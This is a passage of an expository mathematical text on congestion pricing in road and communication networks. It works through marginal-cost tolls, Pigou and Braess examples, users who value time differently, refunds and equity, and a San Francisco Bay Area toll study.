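Communication networks reverse the routing problem, because the link capacities are given and the users choose how much traffic to send. In a model that Kelly, Maulloo and Tan published in 1998, each sender benefits from bandwidth and pays a price per unit on every link they use. The master problem maximizes the senders' total benefit within the link capacities. If each sender's benefit grows ever more slowly as bandwidth increases, the problem has zero duality gap, so there are prices at which selfish senders stay within every capacity and links with spare capacity are free. Take one link with capacity 5 and two senders whose benefits from sending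 $x$ units are $2\sqrt{x}$ and $4\sqrt{x}$. At a price of 1, the first maximizes $2\sqrt{x}-x$ by sending 1 unit and the second maximizes $4\sqrt{x}-x$ by sending 4, which fills the link exactly. At a price of 2, they would send $0.25$ and 1, leaving three quarters of the capacity unused.

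## Marginal-cost tolls for users who value time alike

The commonest target is the optimum. The dual linear program gives tolls for it, as it does for any minimal load, but there is a shorter way. Minimize total latency to find the optimal load $f^*_e$ on every edge, and then charge

$$\tau_e=f^*_e\,\ell_e'(f^*_e),$$

the load times the slope of the latency function at that load. One more user slows everybody on the edge by the slope, and $f^*_e$ users feel it, so the toll equals the delay that the newcomer imposes on the others. The formula presupposes, as Harks and colleagues note, that the authority can toll every edge and that all users have the same value of time.

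With a linear latency function $ax+b$, the toll is $ax$, which equals the delay caused by congestion. Steeper functions give higher tolls. Traffic planners often use a function that the US Bureau of Public Roads proposed in 1964, $\ell(x)=t\,(1+b\,(x/k)^p)$, where $t$ is the travel time on the empty road, $k$ is its capacity and $p$ is typically 4. The marginal-cost toll is then $p$ times the delay from congestion. With $p=4$, if a road takes 10 minutes when empty and 11.5 in traffic, the toll is worth 6 minutes.

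Computing the optimum is usually practical. Paul, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing*, solved for it on eight real road networks with latency functions of this kind. This took half a second on the smallest network, which has 76 edges, and about two minutes on the largest, which has 2,950.

### Why the formula works

An edge with load $x$ contributes $x\,\ell_e(x)$ to total latency. Extra traffic raises that contribution at the rate

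$$\frac{d}{dx}\bigl(x\,\ell_e(x)\bigr)=\ell_e(x)+x\,\ell_e'(x),$$

the *marginal cost* of the edge. The first term is the newcomer's own delay and the second is the extra delay for everyone else. Selfish users take account of only the first.

Suppose the optimum sends some of a commodity's traffic along path $P$, and let $Q$ be any other path open to that commodity. Moving a tiny amount $\delta$ from $P$ to $Q$ changes total latency by about $\delta$ times the marginal cost of $Q$ minus that of $P$. No move can lower total latency at the optimum, so

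$$\sum_{e\in P}\bigl(\ell_e(f^*_e)+f^*_e\,\ell_e'(f^*_e)\bigr)\ \le\ \sum_{e\in Q}\bigl(\ell_e(f^*_e)+f^*_e\,\ell_e'(f^*_e)\bigr).$$

The same flow is an equilibrium of the tolled game if, for every such pair of paths,

$$\sum_{e\in P}\bigl(\ell_e(f^*_e)+\tau_e\bigr)\ \le\ \sum_{e\in Q}\bigl(\ell_e(f^*_e)+\tau_e\bigr).$$

With $\tau_e=f^*_e\,\ell_e'(f^*_e)$ the two conditions are identical, which proves that the tolls implement the optimum.

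### Where convexity comes in

That proof did not use convexity. The first inequality holds at any flow that no small change improves, whether or not the flow is the optimum. Convexity matters in the search for $f^*$, because a solver that stops when no small change helps is guaranteed to have found the optimum only if total latency is convex. Total latency is convex when $x\,\ell_e(x)$ is convex for every edge. Linear and Bureau of Public Roads latency functions satisfy this condition, but one that jumps and then levels off may not.

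In one example, one unit of traffic divides between two identical roads. Each road takes almost no time up to a load of $0.1$ and about 1 beyond it, with a steep but smooth rise in between. At an even split, everyone's delay is about 1 and the roads have the same marginal cost, so the formula gives equal tolls, which leave the split unchanged. But total latency falls to about $0.9$ if one road carries just under $0.1$, because a tenth of the users then travel almost without delay. If the authority finds that flow and computes the tolls at that flow, they implement it.

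The duality argument avoids this difficulty because the target is given and the master problem is linear whatever the shape of the latency functions. It also does not require the slopes of those functions. Suppose the fast road in the Pigou network takes $0.25+0.5x$ up to a load of $0.5$ and $3x-1$ beyond it. The optimum still puts half the traffic on each road, but at that load the fast road's latency function has slope $0.5$ on the left and $3$ on the right. The formula therefore gives a toll of either $0.25$ or $1.5$, and both are wrong. The frozen delays are $1$ on the slow road and $0.5$ on the fast road, and the dual gives the correct toll of $0.5$.

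### The Braess network

In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can slow everybody down. In the standard example, one unit of traffic travels from $s$ to $t$ through either $v$ or $w$. The edges $s\to v$ and $w\to t$ have delay $x$, where $x$ is the amount of traffic on the edge, and the edges $s\to w$ and $v\to t$ always take 1. With only these four edges, half the traffic goes each way and every trip takes $1.5$.

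Now add a shortcut from $v$ to $w$ that takes no time. Going from $s$ to $w$ through $v$ takes at most 1, so it is never slower than the direct edge. The same holds for going from $v$ to $t$ through $w$. At equilibrium everyone takes $s\to v\to w\to t$, and the trip takes 2.

To find the optimum, let $z$ be the amount of traffic on the shortcut and divide the rest evenly between the other two paths. Each congestible edge then carries $(1+z)/2$, and total latency is

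$$2\left(\frac{1+z}{2}\right)^2+(1-z)=\frac32+\frac{z^2}{2}.$$

This is smallest at $z=0$, so the optimum leaves the shortcut empty and has a total latency of $1.5$. Each congestible edge carries a load of $0.5$ and its delay has slope 1, so the toll is $0.5$ on both $s\to v$ and $w\to t$. The other three edges have constant delays and therefore no toll.

| Path | Delay at the optimum | Tolls | Full cost |
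|---|---|---|---|
| $s\to v\to t$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| $s\to w\to t$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| $s\to v\to w\to t$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The shortcut path costs the same as the other two but carries no users. If some users moved to it, they would add to the load on both congestible edges, and the shortcut would become the most expensive path. The duality theorem confirms the tolls, since the users' total cost of $2$, including tolls, minus the $0.5$ the authority collects equals the target's total latency of $1.5$.

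As in the Pigou network, users bear the same cost, counting both delay and tolls, with the tolls as without them. Cole and colleagues prove that with linear latency functions and a single commodity, marginal-cost tolls never lower this cost. Their proof replaces each fixed toll with one that varies with the load, $a_ex$, so that using the edge costs $2a_ex+b_e$. The optimum is still an equilibrium, with the same cost per user as under the fixed tolls. Halving the traffic on every edge of the untolled equilibrium also gives an equilibrium of the new game, with the same cost per user as before, because $2a_ex+b_e$ at half the load equals the original delay. Restoring the full amount of traffic cannot lower the cost per user, so the cost with tolls is at least the cost without them. Other tolls for the Braess network implement the same optimum at a lower cost per user.

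### Fixed tolls and tolls that vary with load

The varying toll in that proof is also a policy that an authority could adopt. It announces the rule $\tau_e(x)=x\,\ell_e'(x)$ and lets the charge rise and fall with traffic. Using an edge then costs exactly its marginal cost, and the Beckmann potential of the tolled game is

$$\sum_e\int_0^{f_e}\bigl(\ell_e(x)+x\,\ell_e'(x)\bigr)\,dx=\sum_e f_e\,\ell_e(f_e),$$

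which is total latency. If total latency is convex, every equilibrium is therefore an optimum.

Without convexity, varying marginal-cost tolls can miss the optimum. On the two identical roads with the jump in delay, the even split is an equilibrium under the varying toll because both roads have the same delay and toll at equal loads. Fixed tolls computed from the true optimum differ between the roads, so the even split is not an equilibrium under them. *The Role of Differentiation in Tolling of Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2021) shows that varying marginal-cost tolls can also miss the optimum when human-driven and automated vehicles share the roads.

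Setting a fixed toll requires knowing $f^*_e$, which depends on every commodity's demand and on the latency functions throughout the network. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) notes that if any of this information is missing, no fixed tolls can guarantee optimal routing in general, and they may do worse than no tolls. A varying toll depends only on the edge's own latency function and current load, so the authority can set it edge by edge. According to *Stability and optimality of multi-scale transportation networks with distributed dynamic tolls* (2018), it remains optimal when the network, the pattern of demand or the total amount of traffic changes. Both kinds of toll will be wrong if the authority uses incorrect latency functions.

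In practice, varying tolls require continuous traffic measurement, and drivers have to learn the price before they choose a route. Some roads already have such tolls, including a fast lane near Tel Aviv that Harks and colleagues describe. Its toll adapts to traffic to guarantee a speed of 70 km/h, rather than to minimize total latency.

*Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini, 2017) uses the Pigou network to show what happens when the authority misjudges demand. The authority expects a quarter of a unit of traffic, all of which would take the fast road at the optimum, so it sets the marginal-cost toll there at $0.25$. One full unit arrives instead. Users fill the fast road until $x+0.25=1$, at a load of $0.75$. Total latency is then $13/16$, or about $0.81$, compared with $0.75$ at the optimum and 1 without tolls, so the outdated toll still achieves three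 quarters of the possible reduction in latency. A toll that rose with the traffic would have stopped the load at $0.5$. Overestimating demand does no harm here, because the toll of $0.5$ for a full unit is optimal at every demand, a property that some other networks share.

Other fixed tolls can make trips slower than they would be with no tolls. Tolls of 1 on both congestible edges of the Braess network also implement the optimum when demand is 1. But if demand is only half a unit, these tolls keep everyone off the shortcut and each trip takes $1.25$. Without tolls, everyone would use the shortcut and each trip would take 1. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues present these as the marginal-cost tolls, but the formula gives $0.5$. With tolls of $0.5$, everyone takes the shortcut when demand is half a unit, which is optimal.

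Paul and colleagues add a permanent surcharge on edges that join well-connected junctions and have few short detours nearby. They prefer this to recomputing fixed tolls whenever demand changes because, they argue, authorities often cannot observe the new demand and cannot revise tolls frequently. When they raised all demands together, by up to a factor of three, the surcharge brought traffic on bottleneck edges 22% to 29% closer to its optimal level on four of the eight networks and made little or no difference on the other four. Worst-case total latency, relative to the optimum, changed by less than a quarter of a percent, so the surcharge did not make the network noticeably faster overall.

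### When users may stay at home

So far, everyone travels regardless of delay and tolls. Demand is *elastic* if users can stay at home instead. In *Bottleneck Links, Variable Demand, and the Tragedy of the Commons* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2011), each user gets a fixed benefit from the trip and travels if it exceeds the delay plus tolls. Total latency is no longer a sensible measure, since it falls to zero when nobody travels. Its natural replacement is *welfare*, the benefits of those who travel minus their delays, which excludes tolls just as total latency does.

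The marginal-cost formula maximizes welfare without any change. Let $B_i(r)$ be the benefit of the last person to travel when the keenest $r$ users of commodity $i$ make the trip. Sending one more user along path $P$ adds that benefit and the path's marginal cost, so when some users travel and others stay at home, the welfare optimum satisfies

$$B_i(r_i)=\sum_{e\in P}\bigl(\ell_e(f_e)+f_e\,\ell_e'(f_e)\bigr)$$

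on every path in use. In the tolled game, users join until $B_i(r_i)=\sum_{e\in P}(\ell_e(f_e)+\tau_e)$. The marginal-cost toll again makes the two conditions the same.

*Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) gives an example with a single road whose delay equals the amount of traffic, $x$. One unit of people could use the road, and they value the trip at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the $x$ who value the trip most travel, the last of them values it at $1-x$. Without a toll, people join until $1-x=x$, so half of them travel. At the welfare optimum $1-x=2x$, so a third travel, and a toll of $1/3$ achieves this.

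| Share who travel | Total latency | Benefit lost by those at home | Sum of the two | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1/3 (toll of 1/3) | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 1/2 (no toll) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

After paying the toll, the travelers keep only about $0.056$ of the $0.167$, and the authority collects the rest. The travelers' share is less than half of what users had without the toll.

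Cole and colleagues use the sum in the fourth column as their measure. Welfare and this sum always add up to the total benefit of everyone's trip, here $0.5$, so maximizing welfare is the same as minimizing the sum. But the two measures give different ratios between the optimum and the equilibrium. Suppose the road's delay is $x^d$ for some large $d$ and every trip is worth 1. At equilibrium everyone travels, the delay is 1, and welfare is zero. Keeping a few people at home would let the rest travel almost without delay, so the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is infinite. For the sum, the price of anarchy is never larger than with fixed demand, so it is at most $4/3$ for linear latency functions.

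Elastic demand also limits the authority's choice of tolls. With fixed demand, raising both Pigou tolls equally changes nobody's route, but with elastic demand it keeps some people at home. On every path in use, the tolls must add up to the last traveler's benefit minus the delay. The authority can still shift charges between edges of a path, but it cannot raise all the tolls together.

A hard limit on traffic requires a second charge. In another example from Su and colleagues, the values lie between 2 and 3 and the same road can take at most half a unit. The marginal-cost toll at that load is $0.5$, far too low to keep the other half away. A further fee of $1.5$, equal to the multiplier of the capacity limit, raises the full cost to $2.5$, which is what the median person would pay.

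When people also choose where to go, they can't all be ranked on a single scale from keen to reluctant. Su and colleagues consider nine units of people who must each go to one of two places. They value each place at between 0 and 3, with every combination of values equally common. With $x$ units of people on a road, the delay is $6x+33$ on the road to the first place and $4x$ on the road to the second. Without tolls, only the half unit of people who value the first place at least 2 more than the second go there, and the delays are 36 and 34. The delays can differ at equilibrium because not everyone treats the two trips as substitutes.

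Welfare now depends on who goes where and how many go. For given loads, assigning people to places to maximize their total benefit is an *optimal transport* problem, and its dual variables act as prices for the places. At the optimum, the 2 units of people who prefer the first place by at least 1 go there. The formula gives tolls of 12 and 28, for full costs of 57 and 56. Because the first place costs 1 more, people choose the optimal assignment themselves, even though everyone on a road pays the same toll and the authority doesn't know individual preferences.

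To set these tolls in advance, the authority must know how valuations are distributed, because the loads depend on that distribution. Load-varying tolls avoid this requirement. Sandholm, in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, used route prices to achieve efficient behavior when the planner lacks such information, without asking users to report their preferences. Sandholm (2004) extended the approach to other activities that harm bystanders. The guarantee in that paper requires users' total payoff to be concave, which corresponds to total latency being convex in the routing game.

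## Tolls for users who value time differently

So far, all users have valued time equally, but real users differ. A user's *value of time* is the amount of money they would pay to save one unit of time. From here on, tolls are in money, and a user with value of time $\theta$ chooses the path that minimizes $\theta$ times the delay plus the tolls.

### Why one marginal-cost toll no longer suffices

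Suppose that in the Pigou network 70% of users value a unit of time at 1 and 30% value it at 3. The optimum still puts half the traffic on each road, because total latency counts everyone's time equally. At that load, one more user on the fast road delays the others by $0.5$ in total. For users to take this delay fully into account, each must pay a toll worth $0.5$ units of their own time, which is $0.5$ for the first group and $1.5$ for the second. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, note that earlier extensions of the marginal-cost argument led to such class-specific tolls. To charge these tolls, the authority would need to know how much each passing driver values time.

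Converting the delay into money at the average value of time, $1.6$, does not give an optimal toll. The toll would be $0.8$ for everyone, and the 30% with the high value of time would all take the fast road, where the delay is then $0.3$. Everyone else would stay on the slow road, because switching would save them $0.7$ units of time, which is worth $0.7$ to them, but cost $0.8$. Total latency would be $0.3\cdot0.3+0.7\cdot1=0.79$, compared with $0.75$ at the optimum.

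A toll of $0.5$ on the fast road makes the optimum the equilibrium. At a load of $0.5$, the fast road saves each user half a unit of time. This saving is worth $1.5$ to the high-value users, so they all take the fast road. It is worth $0.5$ to the others, which equals the toll, so they are indifferent between the roads. The load of $0.5$ consists of all the high-value users and $0.2$ units of the others.

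The average value of time is the wrong basis for the toll because the load depends on the users who are close to switching. Rank users from the highest value of time to the lowest, and let $\theta(u)$ be the value of the user at position $u$. A load of $u$ on the fast road requires a toll of $(1-u)\,\theta(u)$, the time saved multiplied by that user's value of time. At the optimal load of $1/2$, the toll is half the median value of time. The median here is 1, well below the average, because a minority with high values pulls the average up. The formula also works when values vary continuously. If many users have the same value, changing the toll may not change the load. Here, any toll from $0.7$ to $2.1$ leaves the load at $0.3$.

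In the Pigou network, the authority could still get the right toll by converting the marginal-cost toll at the right rate. With more roads, there may be no such rate. Suppose the same users have three parallel roads:

| Road | Delay at load $x$ | Load at the optimum | Delay at the optimum | Delay imposed on others | Toll that implements the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5x$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
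| B | $0.5+x$ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Road A carries only high-value users, road C carries only low-value users, and road B carries some of each. The low-value users must be indifferent between B and C, so B's toll is $0.25$. The high-value users must be indifferent between A and B. They would pay $0.75$ more to save a quarter unit of time on A, so A's toll is $0.25 + 0.75 = 1$. An extra user on A imposes twice as much delay as one on B, but A's toll is four times B's.

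### The class-weighted linear program

Finding these tolls by hand requires guessing which users are on which road. A linear program finds the assignment and the tolls together. Treat users with the same trip and the same value of time as one class $i$, with $d_i$ units of traffic and value of time $\theta_i$, and freeze the delays at the target load, $c_e=\ell_e(u_e)$, as before. The master problem becomes

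$$\min_g\ \sum_i\theta_i\sum_e c_e\,g^i_e\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i g^i_e\le u_e\ \text{ for every edge } e,\quad g\ \text{a feasible flow},$$

where $g^i_e$ is class $i$'s traffic on edge $e$. The weights $\theta_i$ are the only new element. They convert delay into money, so the program finds the assignment with the smallest total value of time spent traveling. Each limit applies to the edge's total load and therefore has a single multiplier $\tau_e$, which is why one toll can serve every class. The dual is

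$$\max\ \sum_i d_i\,\kappa_i-\sum_e u_e\,\tau_e\quad\text{subject to}\quad \kappa_i\le\sum_{e\in P}(\theta_i c_e+\tau_e),\quad \tau\ge0,$$

with one constraint for every class and every path $P$ open to it. The duality proof goes through with $\theta_ic_e$ in place of $c_e$, so tolls can implement every minimal load, whatever the users' values of time.

For the Pigou optimum, let $h$ and $l$ be the amounts of high-value and low-value traffic on the fast road. Using that road instead of the slow one saves a high-value user $1.5$ and a low-value user $0.5$. The cost to minimize is therefore $1.6-1.5h-0.5l$, subject to $h+l=0.5$, $h\le0.3$ and $l\le0.7$. The solution is $h=0.3$ and $l=0.2$, at a cost of $1.05$. With no toll on the slow road and $\tau$ on the fast one, the dual value is

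$$0.3\,\min(3,\ 1.5+\tau)+0.7\,\min(1,\ 0.5+\tau)-0.5\,\tau .$$

Below $\tau=0.5$, everyone would choose the fast road at the frozen delays. Each extra unit of toll adds 1 to users' total cost and subtracts $0.5$ for the target load, so the dual value rises at the rate $1-0.5=0.5$. Just above $\tau=0.5$, only the high-value users would choose the fast road, and the dual value falls, with slope $0.3-0.5=-0.2$. The dual value therefore peaks at $\tau=0.5$, where it equals $0.6+0.7-0.25=1.05$ and closes the duality gap.

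When everyone pays the same toll, the authority can choose only the total load on each road, and the solution of the program determines which class uses which road. Suppose the authority wanted the fast road to carry the same mix of users as the population, $0.15$ units of high-value and $0.35$ of low-value traffic. No common toll achieves this, because the low-value users would stay on the fast road only at a toll of at most $0.5$, and the high-value users would stay on the slow road only at a toll of at least $1.5$.

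The same conflict arises in any network. Take two users with the same trip and values of time $\theta>\theta'$, and suppose that they use paths $P$ and $Q$ respectively. Write $c_P$ and $\tau_P$ for the delay and tolls along $P$. Neither user wants to switch, so

$$\theta c_P+\tau_P\le\theta c_Q+\tau_Q\qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta' c_Q+\tau_Q\le\theta' c_P+\tau_P .$$

Adding the inequalities gives $(\theta-\theta')(c_P-c_Q)\le0$, so the user with the higher value of time takes a path that is at least as fast. The second inequality then shows that this user pays at least as much in tolls. The argument doesn't apply to users with different trips, so someone with a high value of time may well have a slow commute because of where they live.

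### Minimizing time or its money value

Minimizing total latency also minimizes the money value of travel time when all users value time equally, but not necessarily when there are several classes. In the two-class Pigou network, travel time is worth $1.05$ at the flow that minimizes total latency. Its value reaches its minimum, $0.97$, when only the high-value users take the fast road. The toll of $0.8$ produces this second flow, so it does not minimize total latency but happens to minimize the money value of travel time.

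The money-based target also has a marginal-cost formula. Dial (1999), in *Network-Optimized Road Pricing*, studied road networks whose users value time differently. Fleischer and colleagues credit Dial with showing that suitably weighted marginal-cost tolls minimize the value-weighted delay, even with many origins and destinations. Wang and Huang (2013), in *Bi-Criteria System Optimum Traffic Assignment in Networks With Continuous Value of Time*, write the toll as the delay that one more user imposes on others, multiplied by the average value of time of the users *on that edge*. For the Pigou network this toll is $0.3\cdot3=0.9$, which indeed leaves a load of $0.3$.

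The money-based target is harder to find, because the value of total travel time is not a convex function of the classes' loads. Clark, Sumalee and colleagues (2009), in *On the existence and uniqueness of first best tolls in networks*, give an example with two roads and two classes in which a solver can stop at either of two solutions, depending on where it starts. Only one is the true optimum, and the two solutions put the higher toll on different roads. Clark and colleagues point out that British government guidance at the time recommended a money-based benchmark and suggested computing it with an iterative method that cannot guarantee finding the best solution.

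Values of time tend to rise with income, so a money-based target gives more weight to an hour of a rich person's time. In *Congestion Pricing for Efficiency and Equity*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) minimize unweighted travel time, but their reason is that it better reflects environmental impact.

### From a fixed-point proof to linear programming

Cole and colleagues were the first to prove that common tolls can implement the total-latency optimum for very general mixtures of users. Their theorem covers one origin and one destination, continuous latency functions that never decrease, and any distribution of values of time with a finite upper limit. Some such limit is necessary because, if 60% of the users in the Pigou network ignored tolls altogether, they would all take the fast road and no toll could bring its load down to $0.5$.

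Their proof starts with a rule for correcting tolls. Given tolls $\tau$ that lead to an equilibrium load $f$ instead of the target $u$, replace each toll by

$$\tau_e+\frac{f_e}{u_e}-1,$$

but keep it between zero and a high cap. The toll rises where there is too much traffic and falls where there is too little. Under suitable conditions the corrected tolls depend continuously on the old ones, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some vector of tolls stays the same under the rule. At such a fixed point, an edge with too much traffic must have its toll at the cap, and an edge with too little must have a toll of zero. Cole and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the cap is high enough, because some users would be paying enormous tolls with far cheaper routes open to them. Every edge therefore has its target load. They prove this first for finitely many classes and strictly increasing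 latency functions, and reach the general case by taking limits.

The proof does not show how to compute the tolls, and repeating the correction may not lead to them. In the two-class Pigou network, if the tolls start at $0.8$ on the fast road and zero on the slow one, they soon enter a cycle in which the fast road's load repeats the sequence $0.3$, $0.4$, $0.8$.

For finitely many classes and convex latency functions, the same paper also describes the optimal tolls by a set of linear inequalities that contain each class's load on each edge. Fleischer and colleagues object that one optimal load can be split among the classes in many ways, and perhaps only one of them is compatible with any tolls. In the Pigou network, for example, the inequalities have no solution if each edge is assigned the population's mix of classes. The class-weighted program of Fleischer and colleagues treats the split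 as a variable, so the authority needs only the total loads, and the program also provides a proof that tolls exist.

Three papers in 2004 extended the result to many origins and destinations. Fleischer and colleagues proved it for every minimal load and finitely many classes. To cover values of time that vary continuously, they showed that the tolls need never exceed a bound that is exponential in the size of the network but does not depend on the number of classes. One can then approximate a continuous distribution with more and more classes, and because the tolls stay bounded, some sequence of them converges to tolls for the original distribution. Marcotte and Zhu (2009) later gave a simpler existence proof for continuously varying values.

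*Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* starts from the conditions for an equilibrium to reach the total-latency optimum. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos added the target loads to these conditions and reduced the nonlinear system to a linear program and its dual. In transport research, Yang and Huang (2004) asked in *The multi-class, multi-criteria traffic network equilibrium and systems optimum problem* whether the same tolls for all classes can support an optimum measured in time or in money. Clark and colleagues credit them with a method for finding such tolls for the time-based optimum when demand is fixed.

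### Elastic demand

If users can stay at home, common tolls generally cannot maximize welfare measured in time. Maximizing it would require every traveler to pay a toll worth as much time to them as the delay they impose on others. This delay is the same for every class, but a toll of $\tau$ is worth $\tau/\theta$ units of time to a user with value $\theta$. Clark and colleagues prove that no common tolls reach this optimum when classes with different values of time make the same trips.

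Common tolls can still achieve most of the possible gain in welfare. In one example from Clark and colleagues, a single road has delay $12+0.1x$ and two classes of users have values of time 1 and 2. The ideal tolls would be about $2.85$ for one class and $5.71$ for the other. The best common toll, $4.27$, achieves 91% of the possible gain. In a second example, with five roads, common tolls achieve 94.5%. These are toy networks, and Clark and colleagues leave open how large the shortfall can be in general.

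In *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Selfish Users with Elastic Demands* (2006), Karakostas and Kolliopoulos consider a different goal, which is for the people who do travel to take routes that minimize their total latency. They prove that common tolls can achieve this if there are finitely many classes, latency functions are strictly increasing with $x\,\ell_e(x)$ convex and smooth, and demands are continuous, positive, bounded and, in a suitable joint sense, do not rise with cost. This goal ignores the benefit lost by people whom the tolls deter from traveling. For example, any toll on a single road achieves it, because everyone who travels must take the same route.

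Wang and Huang show that when welfare is measured in money, common tolls suffice even if demand is elastic and values of time vary continuously across users. They base each edge's toll on the average value of time of its users.

### Who loses, and what refunds can do

The usual equity objection to tolls is that people with money can buy their way out of congestion, while people without it pay a charge they cannot afford or take a slower road. In the two-class Pigou network, the toll leaves nobody worse off. Without it, everyone spends 1 unit of time, at a cost of 1 to the low-value users and 3 to the high-value users. With the toll of $0.5$, the low-value users still bear a cost of 1, and the high-value users bear $1.5+0.5=2$ in time and toll. This result depends on the slow road never getting congested.

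Suppose instead that the slow road's delay is $0.5+0.5x$ when its load is $x$. Without tolls, two thirds of the traffic takes the fast road and everyone's trip takes $2/3$. The optimum puts half on each road, with delays of $0.5$ and $0.75$, and a toll of $0.25$ on the fast road implements it. Total latency falls from $0.667$ to $0.625$, but the low-value users are now worse off:

| Value of time | Cost without tolls | Cost with the toll | Cost after an equal refund |
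|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.625 |

The last column assumes that the authority divides the revenue of $0.125$ equally among all users, and everyone then gains. More generally, if all users have the same origin and destination and the tolls lower the average delay, an equal refund leaves nobody worse off than before, whatever their value of time. A user who picked a path at random, in proportion to the traffic on it, would expect the average delay and the average toll, and the path the user actually chooses costs no more than that. The refund equals the average toll, so the user's cost after the refund is at most $\theta$ times the average delay.

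With many origins and destinations, this guarantee can fail. The optimum may lengthen one group's trips to shorten another's, and an equal refund would also favor people who pay few tolls. Cole and colleagues consider refunds unrealistic for mixed users because users would need different refunds to offset their tolls. Maheshwari and colleagues cite work by Guo and Yang on combining tolls with refunds so that nobody loses, but Guo and Yang minimize value-weighted travel time instead of total latency.

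Some tolls leave nobody worse off even before refunds, as in the original Pigou network. *Nonnegative Pareto-improving tolls with multiclass network equilibria* (2009) gives mathematical programs for finding such tolls when there are several classes of users, and conditions under which they exist. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, they exist only in special kinds of networks.

Maheshwari and colleagues use a second linear program to find fairer tolls among those that implement the authority's target. It keeps the dual objective of the class-weighted program at its maximum, so every candidate still implements the target. Among these tolls, it minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the gap between classes in how much their costs change relative to no tolls, and the second is a multiple of the average relative cost. Without the second term, the program might equalize the changes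 by charging everyone heavily. How much this method helps depends on the network. In the Pigou network, the authority can only vary the tolls by adding the same charge to both roads, which helps nobody. Alternatively, the authority can choose a fairer target, as Jalota and colleagues do, and use the class-weighted program to find tolls for it.

### The San Francisco Bay Area

Maheshwari and colleagues tested these methods on a model of the Bay Area's freeways with 17 nodes and five toll bridges. In 2019, crossing a bridge cost \$7 in one direction and nothing in the other. They fitted the latency functions to road-sensor data for weekday mornings from January to June 2019, and estimated trips from mobile-phone locations and census data on income and commuting. They assigned each of three income groups its own value of time. The values that best reproduced the observed traffic were \$10, \$30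 and \$70 an hour, so a \$7 toll is worth 42 minutes to the lowest-income group and 6 minutes to the highest.

They compared four new toll schemes with the existing \$7 bridge tolls and with no tolls. The schemes differed in whether all groups paid the same tolls and whether every road could have a toll. When every road could have one, both uniform and group-specific tolls minimized total travel time. The schemes that restricted tolls to some roads were computed with a heuristic and didn't reach the minimum, but they did better than no tolls. The existing tolls did slightly worse than no tolls because they failed to move traffic from the crowded eastern side of the bay to the western side. All four new schemes left the Golden Gate Bridge toll-free, which encouraged some drivers to go around the north of the bay instead of crossing the busy Bay Bridge.

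The possible savings were small. Without tolls, total travel time was only 4% above the minimum. The effects on individual groups were much larger. The following table shows the share of each group whose trip cost at least two hours, with tolls and fuel converted into time at the group's own value:

| Tolls | Low value of time | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 12% | 7% |
| Existing \$7 bridge tolls | 32% | 13% | 12% |
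| Uniform, any road | 41% | 17% | 10% |
| Uniform, some roads | 27% | 11% | 8% |
| By group, any road | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| By group, some roads | 25% | 11% | 7% |

Uniform tolls on any road give the least travel time, but they nearly double the share of low-value travelers with such costly trips, compared with no tolls. Tolls that differ by group give the same travel time with a much smaller increase in that share. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that all groups prefer the other three schemes to the existing tolls. This holds for average costs, but group-specific tolls on any road leave slightly more middle-value travelers above two hours than the existing tolls do (14% against 13%).

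Charging by group brings back the problem of observing each driver's value of time. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest using income as a proxy, through discounts or rebates like those in existing toll-relief programs in California, Virginia and New York. Their cost figures leave out how the authority uses the revenue, which was highest under uniform tolls on any road, so refunds could offset some of the losses in the table. The model also assumes a fixed number of car trips, which they defend by arguing that morning trips are mostly commutes and public transport in the area is sparse.

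## Choosing among tolls: low charges, untolled edges and caps

In the Braess network, marginal-cost tolls of $0.5$ on the two congestible edges leave each user with a total cost of 2 in time and tolls, the same as with no tolls. Replacing them with a single toll of $0.5$ on the shortcut lowers everyone's cost to $1.5$. At the optimum, the path through the shortcut has a delay of 1, so the toll raises its cost to $1.5$, the same as the other two paths. Users gain nothing by switching to it, so nobody pays the toll. Cole and colleagues use this comparison to argue against marginal-cost tolls when users do not get the money back.

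The half-ray of tolls that starts from the marginal-cost tolls does not contain this solution, because scaling leaves the shortcut untolled. The authority has to search the whole set of valid tolls to find it.

### The polyhedron of valid tolls

Suppose that all users value time alike. Write $c_e$ for the delay on edge $e$ at the target load $u$, and give each commodity $i$ a label $p^i_v$ for every node $v$, as in the compact form of the dual. Tolls $\tau\ge0$ implement $u$ exactly when some labels satisfy

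$$p^i_w-p^i_v\le c_{vw}+\tau_{vw}\ \text{ on every edge},\qquad \sum_e u_e(c_e+\tau_e)=\sum_i d_i\,(p^i_{t_i}-p^i_{s_i}).$$

The inequalities ensure that no path costs less than the difference between its end labels. The equation requires the users' total cost to be no more than if everyone were on a cheapest path. These linear conditions describe the polyhedron of valid tolls, and a linear program can find the best of them for any linear goal. Hearn and Ramana first studied such secondary goals. Revenue, $\sum_e u_e\tau_e$, is linear in the tolls. A cap on one toll, a ban on tolling an edge ($\tau_e=0$), and a limit on what a trip may cost in time and tolls ($p^i_{t_i}-p^i_{s_i}\le K$) are all linear constraints. If no valid tolls meet the extra conditions, the program has no solution, and the authority knows that it cannot meet its target.

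For the Braess optimum, the conditions reduce to two. The outer paths must have equal tolls, since both have a delay of $1.5$, and the shortcut path must not be cheaper:

$$\tau_{sv}+\tau_{vt}=\tau_{sw}+\tau_{wt},\qquad \tau_{vw}+\tau_{wt}\ge\tau_{vt}+0.5 .$$

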